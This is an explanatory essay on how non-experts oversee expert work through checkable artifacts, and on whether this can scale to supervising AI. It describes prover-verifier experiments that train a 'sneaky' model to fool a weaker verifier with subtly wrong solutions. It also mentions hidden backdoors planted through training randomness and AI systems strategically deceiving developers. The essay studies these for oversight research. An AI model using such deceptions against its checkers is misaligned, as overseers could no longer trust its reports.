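# How non-experts hold experts to account through checkable work, and whether the same can be done with AI

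## Who oversees whom, and what a checkable artifact is

People often have to accept or reject work that they could not have done themselves. Shareholders rely on accounts they cannot reconstruct, jurors weigh DNA evidence, and journal editors publish papers in fields where they have never worked. Societies have built institutions to deal with this problem, such as financial audit, peer review and cross-examination, and most of them require the expert to hand over something that another person can examine. AI safety researchers face a version of the same problem, because people increasingly supervise AI systems whose work they cannot judge unaided. Some of these researchers take the older institutions as evidence that a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. Others reply that the institutions depend on reputation, repeat business and punishment, which may not influence an AI system.

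On October 21, 2026, the PHP project, which maintains a programming language for websites, released an emergency fix for two faults that could let a stranger run code on someone else's server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of them to memory handling. If a request hit PHP's memory limit at a particular moment, half-prepared data could stay behind, and PHP could later treat it as valid. The owner of a small online shop could not have found this fault, written the fix, or told a good fix from a bad one by reading it. But the owner still had to decide whether to install it, as the makers of Drupal, a website-building program, had pointed out hours earlier in *Critical PHP update on Wednesday, October 21, 2026 (14:00 UTC)* (2026). According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*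 (2026), operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell that they had it. An owner could check the version number, but had to trust the programmers who wrote and reviewed the new version that it was any good.

Economists would call the shop owner the principal and the programmer the agent, who acts on the principal's behalf. The agent knows things about the work that the principal cannot easily find out, which is called an information asymmetry. A driver who must take a mechanic's word that the gearbox is worn out is in the same position as the principal. When the work requires expertise, the principal is an overseer, meaning the person or body that must accept or reject the work without being able to produce it. The agent is the expert, whether human or AI. Often a third party, the checker, examines the work on the overseer's behalf.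 The checker may be a person or a program.

### What makes work checkable

A checkable artifact is something an expert hands over that lets someone else test the expert's claim with less effort than it would take to do the work. For example, finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given 250-digit number takes an enormous amount of computing, but anyone given the two primes can multiply them on a laptop and check the result against the original number.

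A check on such an artifact must be complete and sound. Completeness means that correct work can be made to pass. In the factoring example, multiplying the true factors always gives the original number. Soundness means that incorrect work fails, even when its author is trying to deceive. An expert can't find a wrong pair that gives the right product, because none exists. Both properties are relative to a specification, which states what the work is supposed to show or do. If the overseer asks only for "two whole numbers whose product is N", an expert can pass the check by handing over 1 and N, without doing any factoring.

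In symbols, a check is a procedure V that takes a claim x and an artifact w and either accepts or rejects.

- Completeness: for every correct x there is some w such that V(x, w) accepts.
- Soundness: for every incorrect x and every w, V(x, w) rejects.

Soundness is the harder property to establish because it covers "every w" rather than "some w". An honest expert needs to find only one artifact that passes, but a sound check must reject every artifact a dishonest expert could construct for a false claim, and testing it on honest mistakes doesn't show that it will. Computer scientists often accept a small chance of error because repeating the check can shrink it. If correct claims always pass and a false claim has a one-in-three chance of passing each round, a false claim survives twenty independent rounds about once in 3.5 billion attempts. Human checkers are seldom that independent, since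 people with the same training tend to overlook the same faults.

A recent proof in mathematics shows how much work the specification takes. On November 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can verify every step. Volunteers certified it a day later, and Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they checked. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof. Several proof checkers accepted that proof, including two that have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false one. The checkers ran on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them. But they would also have accepted a sound proof of a slightly different theorem,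 so the volunteers had to confirm that Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. Two independent tools matched his theorem against the formal statement in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, but the assurance that Mathlib's statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis came from human specialists who had vetted it.

Non-mathematical artifacts, such as software exploits, can also be checkable. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, recounts that researchers had found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so they stayed unfixed in software that powers some 70% of websites. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with help from AI, wrote working exploits. Specialists can argue for years about whether a bug is dangerous, but anyone can see that it is by watching a program use it to break into a test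 server. An exploit shows that a server has a security hole, but no equally simple artifact shows that a repaired server has none left.

Many overseers have to rely on much weaker artifacts. In the United States, courts and Congress oversee expert agencies by requiring them to keep a record, give reasons and disclose information. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that these requirements let generalists review an agency without matching its expertise, but increasingly by replacing questions of substance with questions of procedure. The requirements also take a lot of work to meet. Revising one number in the federal air-quality standard for fine particles took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. And when a record is too technical for overseers to use, they still end up deferring to the agency. During the deliberations over *Chevron*, a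 1984 case that depended partly on the modeling of emissions, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

### Six institutions and their checkers

| Institution | Expert | What the expert hands over | Who checks it | Who finally decides | What happens to a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Mathematician or AI system | A proof, on paper or in a formal language | Referees, or proof-checking software | Journal editor, then other mathematicians | Loss of standing; rarely any formal penalty |
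| Peer review | Research scientist | A manuscript, sometimes with data | Usually two or three referees | Journal editor | Retraction; possible loss of grants or post |
| Code review | Programmer | A code change, usually with tests | Another programmer and automated tests | Project maintainer, then the user who installs it | Removal of the change; loss of the right to contribute |
| Financial audit | A company's managers and accountants | Accounts and the records behind them | Outside auditor | Shareholders and lenders | Fines, bans, sometimes prison |
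| Drug application | Pharmaceutical company | Trial data and analyses | The regulator's scientific reviewers | Senior officials of the regulator | Refusal or withdrawal of approval; prosecution |
| Courtroom evidence | Expert witness | A report and testimony | Opposing lawyer and rival expert; a judge may screen the evidence first | Judge or jury | Exclusion of the evidence; loss of future work; prosecution for perjury |

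Most of the human checkers in the table are experts. A referee works in the author's field, an auditor is an accountant, and a code reviewer could often have written the change. The people who could not do the work (the editor outside her own specialty, the shareholder, the software user, the juror) rely on what the checker tells them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) finds the same use of expert checkers in other fields. A pharmacist checks a doctor's prescription before the patient gets the drug, a supervisor checks a bank's balance sheet, and both have something to lose. This arrangement has a mixed record, since referees have passed fraudulent papers and supervised banks have failed.

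A doctor trusts a medical paper because a journal published it. The editor published it because referees recommended it, and the referees read the author's manuscript, usually without the patient records behind it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) counts peer review among the tasks where no mechanical check can establish correctness. It gives the example of a paper whose data nobody could verify, which led the World Health Organization to pause the hydroxychloroquine arm of a major trial in 2020. The paper was retracted only after the pause.

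For company accounts the chain is shorter, from shareholder to auditor to the company's own accountants. The shareholder never sees the ledgers, but reads an opinion that the auditor signs after examining part of them. Someone who buys shares based on this opinion is trusting one accountant's judgment of other accountants.

The precedents therefore bear on AI differently, depending on who checks whom. Referees and authors have roughly equal expertise, so peer review is mainly evidence that equals can check one another and that outsiders can rely on the result. If AI systems come to exceed every human specialist, no human will be able to referee their work as an equal. Evidence that a weaker party can check a stronger one has to come from cases where the checkers are people who know much less than the expert, or simple programs, such as proof checkers, that need no knowledge of the field.

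### Why a novice cannot simply pick the right expert

An overseer could try to avoid all this by choosing an expert who deserves trust, but Hardwig (1985) explained in *Epistemic Dependence* why such experts are hard to identify. Suppose a layperson B believes a claim p because an expert A believes it. B has not done the inquiry behind p, may be unable to do it, cannot weigh A's evidence and perhaps cannot even understand it. Hardwig thought B's belief could still be rational if B has good reasons to think that A has good reasons. But B's reasons are about A and add nothing to the case for p. B would generally need to know what A knows to find out whether A is an expert, since pointed questions expose only the more obvious quacks.

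B can ask another expert, C, about A. B is then in the shareholder's position, trusting C's judgment of A while still having none of the evidence for p. Hardwig commented that this refines and lengthens B's dependence but does not end it, and that a sound chain must end with someone who has the evidence. B cannot escape by arguing either, because only people with A's training can tell whether B's objection is good. Hardwig did allow B to refuse to defer when A has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He noted that bad faith matters less among peers, because they can test the argument instead of having to accept it.

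Experts are also laypeople for much of their working lives. Hardwig's example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors, who examined more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of them would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) thought that Hardwig had underestimated the reasons a novice can have to trust an expert, and asked how a novice might choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of further experts, ratings and credentials, signs of bias, and past track records. The arguments help less than one would expect, because they are largely what Goldman called esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot judge. A novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not,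 which is reasonable but inconclusive evidence that the first knows more. Quick, polished delivery is much weaker evidence, because witnesses can rehearse it.

Counting heads has a flaw that Goldman stated in terms of probability. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis H. Learning that Y believes it as well should raise a novice's confidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

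If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, both probabilities equal 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence, nor would the agreement of a thousand such disciples. Credentials share some of this weakness because they too record the agreement of other experts. Bias is easier to spot. Goldman cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with drug company sponsors. But when a whole field shares a bias, a novice has little chance of seeing it.

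Goldman considered track records perhaps the best evidence, because a statement that only experts can judge now may later become one that anyone can check. Almost nobody today can say whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to. A forecaster who keeps being right about such things must know something. But the novice has to wait for the outcome and needs access to the record, and Goldman pointed out that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how a witness did in earlier cases.

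*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later response to Goldman, distinguishes judging the issue from judging the people who testify about it. Goldman and his successors chose to judge the people, with good reason, because the issue is by definition beyond the novice. A checkable artifact partly changes this by turning some of an esoteric question into one that an outsider, or a program acting for the outsider, can settle today, just as anyone will be able to check the predicted eclipse in 2130. How much of the question can be settled this way depends on the field.

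### AI systems and the companies that build them

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two well-known statements of the problem. Amodei and colleagues asked in 2016 how to make good use of limited human oversight when training AI. Bowman and colleagues asked in 2022 how to supervise systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Oversight can therefore be difficult because there is too much work to check or because the work is too hard to follow. Bodkin and colleagues expect the quantity of AI work to overwhelm human overseers long before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

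*Supervising unreliable experts*, by the blogger yondonfu, treats this as the ordinary task of managing specialists who make mistakes. It adds that managers who take part in reviews learn enough of the subject to ask better questions next time. That benefit depends on people continuing to look at the work. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code anymore, and cite randomized experiments in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well.

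Overseeing an AI system means deciding whether to accept a particular piece of its work, such as a proof or a code change, while overseeing its developer means asking whether the company follows sound procedures and reports its tests truthfully. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, and Bodkin and colleagues note that its auditors examine whether management processes exist. Such a certificate doesn't show whether a particular code change contains a fault. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick an important contribution and question the people responsible for it, without AI assistance. Development of that contribution would stop if nobody could explain it. This comes closer to checking the work, but the auditors would be testing what the staff understand, not the code itself.

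The older institutions carry over to developers fairly easily, because a developer is a company with money, contracts and officers whom a court can punish, whereas nobody can fine or imprison a model. In practice the two jobs form one chain. The public relies on a regulator or auditor to examine the company, and the company's staff accept or reject what the AI system produces. An audit can show that the staff are honest and competent, but they still need a way to test the system's work.

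## The case that checkable artifacts are enough

### Is evaluation easier than generation?

A company's staff may be able to test work they could not have done, because judging work is often easier than producing it. Jan Leike based a research strategy on this idea in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, which he wrote while leading alignment research at OpenAI. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Leike proposed building an AI system to do this research, so that people could spend their time evaluating its output. The system would not have to be fully trustworthy, because people would mistrust its work and discard whatever they could not rigorously evaluate.

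Leike thought that in many fields, evaluating work is easier than doing it. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture that implies many problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Most spectators can tell who is winning a football match, though few could play in it. A buyer can compare two smartphones without knowing how to build either. Employers spend far less time evaluating an employee than the employee spends working, and if these evaluations were worthless, companies that skipped them would outcompete the rest. Leike also described what happens when evaluation is hard. Buyers of nutritional supplements would need laboratory equipment to find out what is in the bottle, and many supplements lack the ingredients or benefits promised on the label.

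Leike's most detailed example was NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that once had separate committees review the same papers. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours combined. Yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and for papers rated highly enough for a talk or a spotlight, they agreed on acceptance 94% of the time. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of decisions (0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625). Committees can also agree because they share a blind spot. Leike claimed only that reviewers can evaluate whether a paper belongs at NeurIPS, and left open whether NeurIPS papers advance science.

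Leike granted some exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is yours, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether a file contains an encrypted dog. He also warned that work made to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For example, someone can plant a hidden weakness in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer unfamiliar with this trick would approve the code. Reviewers may also have to read suspicious code without running it, in case it does damage. He thought rewriting such code from scratch could then be easier than finding the flaw.

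Even so, he thought pessimists about evaluation also had a problem. If people can't recognize good alignment research, a human who solves the alignment problem won't be able to convince anyone else, and every AI developer will have to find the solution independently.

Evaluators can also get help from AI assistants. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) gave the example of a model that writes an entire code base. People would miss many of its bugs, but if a second model points to a line and gives an input that triggers the bug, a person can confirm it fairly easily. In an earlier experiment at OpenAI, people who read a model's criticisms of a summary found 50% more flaws in it than people working alone. Leike imagined people using assistants they can evaluate to help them evaluate stronger ones, and so on. He conceded that people would soon rely on assistants whose work they could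 not judge directly, and that nobody had a good way to tell when to trust one. He saw similar chains in human organizations, where the head of a company must evaluate specialists in subjects she doesn't know. He guessed that people evaluate the hardest work, such as economic policy, rather badly.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is encouraged by the history of science. Scalable oversight has to reward a model for giving true answers that no human knows or can verify, and scientists have repeatedly converged on truths that nobody knew beforehand. Hubinger notes that people can observe whether some ideas solve practical problems or predict the results of experiments. Markets also reward good ideas before the results are in, because an inventor who convinces investors gets money now. He is more skeptical of peer review, since researchers who write to please reviewers often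 try one analysis after another until something looks significant. He thinks that much of the best science comes from people who care about a problem, work on it for years and share what they find in good faith. His account is therefore good evidence that a community can reach the truth without an all-knowing judge, but weaker evidence that checkable artifacts are enough, because it relies so heavily on scientists' good faith.

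### Why a sound check needs no trust in the expert

Suppose an expert claims that 2,021,027 is not a prime number. An overseer working alone could try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The first 168 primes all leave a remainder, and only the 169th, which is 1,009, divides it exactly. But if the expert hands over the numbers 1,009 and 2,003, the overseer needs a single multiplication:

1,009 × 2,003 = 2,021,027

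The advantage of checking a factorization over finding one grows with the size of the number. Doubling the number of digits roughly squares the number of trial divisions but only quadruples the work of long multiplication. There are much faster ways to factor than trial division, but no known method for ordinary computers is nearly as fast as multiplying.

The overseer doesn't need to know who supplied the two factors, by what method or with what motive, because a false pair would fail the check. A more intelligent liar would do no better, and a good reputation or the threat of prison would not make the check more reliable. Unlike Hardwig's layperson, the overseer has evidence for the claim itself, though she still has to trust her own arithmetic and must have asked the right question.

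Overseers can ask a language model for artifacts of this kind. *LLM verification* (2025) suggests having the model write a Lean proof that a proof checker can verify, tests that can be run on its code, or a checklist that an independent model can go through item by item. Only the Lean proof comes close to the soundness of the two factors. Checking that code passes a specific test is easy, but it is hard to verify that the code meets its specification, because it may fail on an input that nobody tested.

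### Prover-verifier games

Most expert work does not come with anything as easy to check as a pair of factors. A prover-verifier game trains a strong model, the prover, to write out its work so that a weaker model, the verifier, can check it. The hope is that people will also find such work easier to check.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tested this at OpenAI on grade-school math problems with known answers. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family, but developers had spent about a thousand times as much computing power on the prover's initial training as on the verifier's. The game went in rounds:

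1. The prover writes several solutions to each problem. In the opening round, the wrong ones are ordinary mistakes.
2. The verifier trains on these solutions and the known answers, and learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
3. The prover then trains in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
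4. The researchers add the new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, to the training data for a fresh verifier, and a new round begins.

The reward that worked best was simple. Let s be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's solutions to the same problem in the same role.

- If s is above zero and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky), the reward is s.
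- If s is above zero and the solution does not suit the role, the reward is −s.
- Otherwise the reward is −1.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the deceptions changed over rounds of training. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from the first round set the problem up correctly but gave 5 times 9 as 36. By the third round the arithmetic was right, but the solution multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made the father 75, and a checker who only redid the sums would have accepted it.

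To measure legibility, meaning how easily people can check a solution, Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. For comparison, they also trained a model for correct answers alone. That model became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually largely unintelligible, and people made nearly twice as many errors in judging them. With the prover-verifier game, people judged the helpful solutions about as well as those of the starting model, but the prover kept half of the accuracy gain. The researchers call the lost accuracy a legibility tax. On their benchmark, it was about 20 percentage points (60% of answers correct instead of 80%).

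The verifiers also became harder to fool. When the researchers trained new provers only to deceive them, verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size could still be fooled until the fourth round, while those a hundredth of its size resisted every attack after the first. Verifiers a ten-thousandth of the prover's size made training unstable. Verifiers as large as the prover did not get harder to fool over successive rounds, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. The researchers could not rule out that they had chosen poor settings for these last two sizes.

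This soundness is much weaker than what the two factors provide, because the verifier had withstood only the attacks the researchers tried. The game also produced a skilled deceiver, since people got worse at spotting the sneaky solutions in later rounds, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The experiment is limited evidence about overseers who know less than the expert, for two reasons. The contractors were judging grade-school math, which most of them could probably have done themselves with more time, so they were short of time rather than knowledge. The verifier also learned from known answers. Overseers who don't know the answers would need a verifier that learned on easier problems and still works on the hard ones. Kirchner and colleagues trained on only one set of problems and did not test whether a verifier can do this.

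They did suggest avoiding the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and another explain the solution. In February 2026, Kim and Lee tried a version of this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver only for correctness and then froze it. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it, without changing the answer. A sneaky version of the translator was given the correct answer and learned to argue convincingly for a wrong one. When the solver was wrong, the honest translator had to repeat the wrong answer but got no reward for making it convincing.

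| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver's work after translation | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss in accuracy nearly disappeared. But Kim and Lee used small, old models and had no people check the translations. They also note that their ordinary game did not let the prover reason before writing its proof, which could explain part of its poor score. So the experiment shows that a model can rewrite its answers for a checker while losing almost no accuracy, but it does not yet show that the rewriting helps a human overseer.

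### Wentworth's objection and Christiano's reply

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the principle that verification is easier than generation comes from a biased sample. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. The conjecture that P ≠ NP therefore supports only the claim that verification is easier than generation among problems where verification is easy. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, but no procedure can tell for every possible program whether it will halt.

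Wentworth's everyday examples are more worrying for an overseer. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find a flaw that makes his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He didn't know to look for the flaw when he bought the object, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. A badly placed screen makes people bend their necks without noticing, and the pain comes hours later. Wentworth accepts that buyers can easily get the properties they know how to check, but he thinks these leave out many of the properties they care about. He thinks the same will be true of alignment research that people delegate to AI.

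He added several harder cases in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. Someone shopping for a fridge can't write a test for which one best serves her long-term values. A mathematical proof wouldn't help, because she couldn't tell whether its assumptions about her values were right. If 100 workers each make one part of a product and it fails, a worker may never learn whether his part caused the failure. A reader can check a biology paper for clumsy fraud but often can't tell from the paper alone whether its result is true. Someone who pays a contractor for software may find that stating exactly what it should do takes as much work as writing it. These are all problems with the specification or with missing information, so a cleverer checker would not solve them.

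In 2022, Wentworth and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models on human feedback, disagreed about whether portable air conditioners with two hoses cool much better than those with one. Christiano cited official efficiency ratings and a review site's tests, which found little difference. Wentworth, in *Preregistration*, thought it more likely that the ratings were meaningless and that the reviewers had botched their test. Air conditioners are about as simple as expert work gets, yet the two disagreed about whether the people who check them for buyers had done so properly.

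Christiano replied to the halting example in the comments on that post. He argued that an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible piece of work, because she can send back anything she finds unclear. If she asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that measures 6.0000001 inches, she can ask for a taller pile. If she asks for a program that halts, she can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. Another commenter observed that "verify" here means checking a supplied proof, and the programmer in Wentworth's example had supplied none. Similarly, it is hard to confirm that a large number is the product of exactly two primes from the number alone, but easy if its maker also supplies the primes. In these cases the overseer has difficulty because she accepts work without a checkable artifact.

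Wentworth answered that an adversary would look for work that seems perfectly clear to the overseer but is wrong. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If the penalty for missing one were death, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that if the penalty for making an error were death, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He thought a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegation to work. How well that chance protects against fraud depends on what an expert stands to lose by being caught.

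Christiano and Wentworth's disagreement came closest to being testable when they discussed software security. A defender has to look everywhere for a flaw that an attacker could have hidden anywhere, so Christiano agreed that it is very hard to verify that a program is secure. But a correct report of a flaw is usually easy to confirm, and AI systems could do the searching. He had looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. Wentworth objected that people would not notice the cases that fooled them, and took the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often can't follow a correct criticism. Christiano suggested looking at cases where the truth eventually comes out. If people can't follow an argument that a program is vulnerable,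 for example, the person making it can demonstrate the flaw by attacking the program.

Another commenter asked how this helps verify that no flaws remain, which is the claim overseers most need to check. Confirming reported bugs one by one does not establish it, just as the PHP exploits could show that a server had a hole but not that a repaired one was safe. Christiano's reply works well for an overseer who wants useful research and can discard whatever she can't check, but less well for someone deciding whether to release a powerful AI system. Wentworth argues that a single property can be enough to block a release if people's survival depends on it and nobody can verify it. Whether a system is strategically deceiving its developers could be such a property.

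### Which alignment research can people check?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between Leike's and Wentworth's, because he thinks the answer depends on the kind of research. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks, and people can see whether it improved. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science. Researchers need judgment to interpret experiments and decide which to run next, but wrong interpretations tend to lead to predictions that fail. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating such work wherever they can use experiments or formal methods such as mathematics, so he is optimistic about letting AI systems do it.

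He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, where people can evaluate a claim only by thinking and arguing about it. In alignment, this includes describing threats that have not appeared yet, judging proposals that nobody can test, and making the overall case that a system is safe. The closest comparisons are philosophy, futurism and political debate, where intelligent people have long disagreed. Alignment researchers already disagree about which of their colleagues' conceptual work is good.

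Dividing the work into smaller pieces may not help enough. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of average online workers could evaluate a new result in string theory, even if each took a small part of the question and listened to AI systems debate it. Human string theorists might have the same trouble with superhuman string theory. But he thinks overseers can start with the easier task of evaluating AI research that is at the level of the best human experts and comes from systems that are not deliberately sabotaging it.

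Carlsmith's plan is to automate experimental research first and use it to improve how people evaluate everything else. AI systems could run large numbers of experiments on oversight methods, for example, or study what happens inside other models. He is cautiously optimistic that people could build an AI researcher as good as the best humans without major conceptual advances that they could test only by argument. Someone would still have to judge from the experimental results whether the system is safe enough to use, and that judgment is partly conceptual.

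When people evaluate a human colleague's conceptual work, they usually have evidence beyond the work itself, often including good reason to believe that the colleague was honestly trying to get it right. Carlsmith expects this kind of evidence to be harder to get for an AI system. Its overseers would then depend more on the work alone, and conceptual work is the hardest kind to check.

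## The case that reputation, repeated dealings and penalties do the work

A human expert who cheats can lose her job and her reputation. Some people who doubt that checkable artifacts are enough think human institutions depend mostly on this threat. Referees and auditors see only part of the evidence, so a determined cheat would often get past them. On this view, the institutions succeed anyway because the threat deters most experts from trying to cheat.

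If reputation, repeated dealings and penalties keep most experts honest, an institution's good record is weak evidence that its checks are good. Suppose 1,000 experts submit work to a checker who catches one fake in ten. If fear of getting caught keeps all but ten of them honest, the checker misses nine fakes, and about 99% of the accepted work is genuine. If the experts had nothing to fear and all cheated, the same checker would let 900 fakes through. Someone who had seen only the first case might wrongly conclude that such a check can control any expert, including an AI system.

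### How much an expert has to lose

Economists have worked out how large and how likely a penalty must be to keep people honest. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) treated crime as an ordinary choice, in which people commit an offense if they expect to do better from it than from other uses of their time and money. He thought offenders differ from everyone else in their costs and benefits, but need not differ in their basic motives.

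Let g be what an expert gains by cheating, p the chance of getting caught, and F the fine. The gain may be the proceeds of a fraud or just the effort saved by skipping a tedious step. An expert who cares only about the average outcome stays honest if

pF ≥ g.

A 10% chance of a $1 million fine therefore deters any gain up to $100,000, and so does a 1% chance of a $10 million fine. The rarer, larger fine costs society less because it takes fewer police and courts. Becker suggested that this is why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished severely but convicted few offenders. But he also cited estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States, which found that offenders usually respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. Auditors and scientists may respond differently from robbers and car thieves, but the finding gives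 overseers reason to doubt that a very harsh penalty can make up for a very weak check.

Most professionals are never fined, but they can lose future work. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked how far the threat of lost business could keep sellers honest without the courts. In their model, managers care only about wealth, and buyers can't judge quality before they buy. But buyers talk to one another, so a seller who cheats one buyer loses all of them as customers.

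The threat of losing customers is not enough by itself to keep sellers honest. Under ordinary competition, the price of a good product just covers the cost of making it, so a seller who loses future customers gives up no profit. He earns more by selling shoddy goods once at the price of good ones. Klein and Leffler concluded that sellers stay honest only if the price includes a premium above cost and the future premiums are together worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. They likened the premium to protection money that customers pay. Two centuries earlier, Adam Smith had similarly observed that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

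Competition would normally eliminate such a premium. In the model it survives because new sellers must first spend money on things they can't resell, such as a sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop, and the premium only repays that spending. The spending works like collateral, because a seller who loses his customers also loses the value of what he bought. A professional's specialized skills can serve as similar collateral.

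For an expert, the premium is the yearly income r that she earns above what her next best job would pay. Only this difference counts, because an expert who could earn just as much elsewhere loses nothing when her clients leave. Let d be the discount factor, meaning the value today of a dollar that arrives in a year. An expert who gets caught loses r in every later year, and that loss is worth

dr + d²r + d³r + … = dr/(1 − d).

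Adding the fine gives the full condition for honesty:

p(F + dr/(1 − d)) ≥ g.

For example, an expert might stand to gain $100,000 by cheating, earn $60,000 a year more than she could elsewhere, and face no fine. If d is 0.95, her future premium is worth 0.95 × 60,000 / 0.05, or $1,140,000. With a 5% chance of getting caught, she expects to lose $57,000, so cheating pays. With a 10% chance, she expects to lose $114,000, so she stays honest. A check that misses nine cheats in ten is therefore enough to deter her. If the overseer can catch her only 5% of the time, a fine of $860,000 on top of the lost income would raise her expected loss to $100,000, equal to her gain from cheating.

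The calculation assumes that a cheat keeps the gain even when caught. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out a related model, which Gary Becker and George Stigler published in 1974, of officials who might take bribes. An official who gets caught drops to the wage he could earn elsewhere and doesn't keep the bribe. The same is true of an expert if the overseer checks the work before accepting it. She then collects g only when the check misses, and the condition becomes

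p(F + dr/(1 − d)) ≥ (1 − p)g.

For the expert above, this only slightly lowers the necessary chance of detection, from 8.8% to 8.1%. It makes a much larger difference when every fake is caught by a check such as multiplying two factors to confirm a factorization. Then p is 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so even an expert with nothing to lose can't gain by cheating. If p is even slightly below 1, such an expert will cheat whenever it benefits her.

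The same formula shows why penalties can't replace checks altogether. If p is zero, the threat of losing a career deters nobody. Checks also limit what a cheat can gain. Klein and Leffler found that buyers can pay a smaller premium if they can rule out the worst goods before purchase. Similarly, a referee who reliably spots crude fabrication leaves a dishonest author with only the subtler kinds, which take more work.

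### When the expert has little to lose

If overseer and expert will deal with each other only once, and nobody else will hear how it went, the expert has no future income at stake. Deterrence then requires that the fine multiplied by the chance of detection at least equal the gain from fraud (pF ≥ g). With a 10% chance of detection, only a fine of $1 million or more would deter the $100,000 fraud. Withholding the fee until after the check helps, but the most the expert can lose that way is the fee.

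Reputation can also fail when the expert has other clients. Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers know which firm made what they bought, and that a firm caught cheating can't return to the industry under a new name. If buyers can't tell sellers apart, a bad product damages the whole trade, so each seller has little reason to avoid selling one.

An expert close to retirement also has less to lose. With one year of work left, getting caught costs her 0.95 × $60,000, or $57,000. Even certain detection would not deter her from a $100,000 fraud if she could keep the money. Klein and Leffler showed that a known final date also weakens the incentive to be honest in earlier periods. Customers expect to be cheated in the last period, so they refuse to pay a premium then. The seller therefore has no future premium to protect in the period before, and will cheat then too. Customers can foresee this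 as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first sale.

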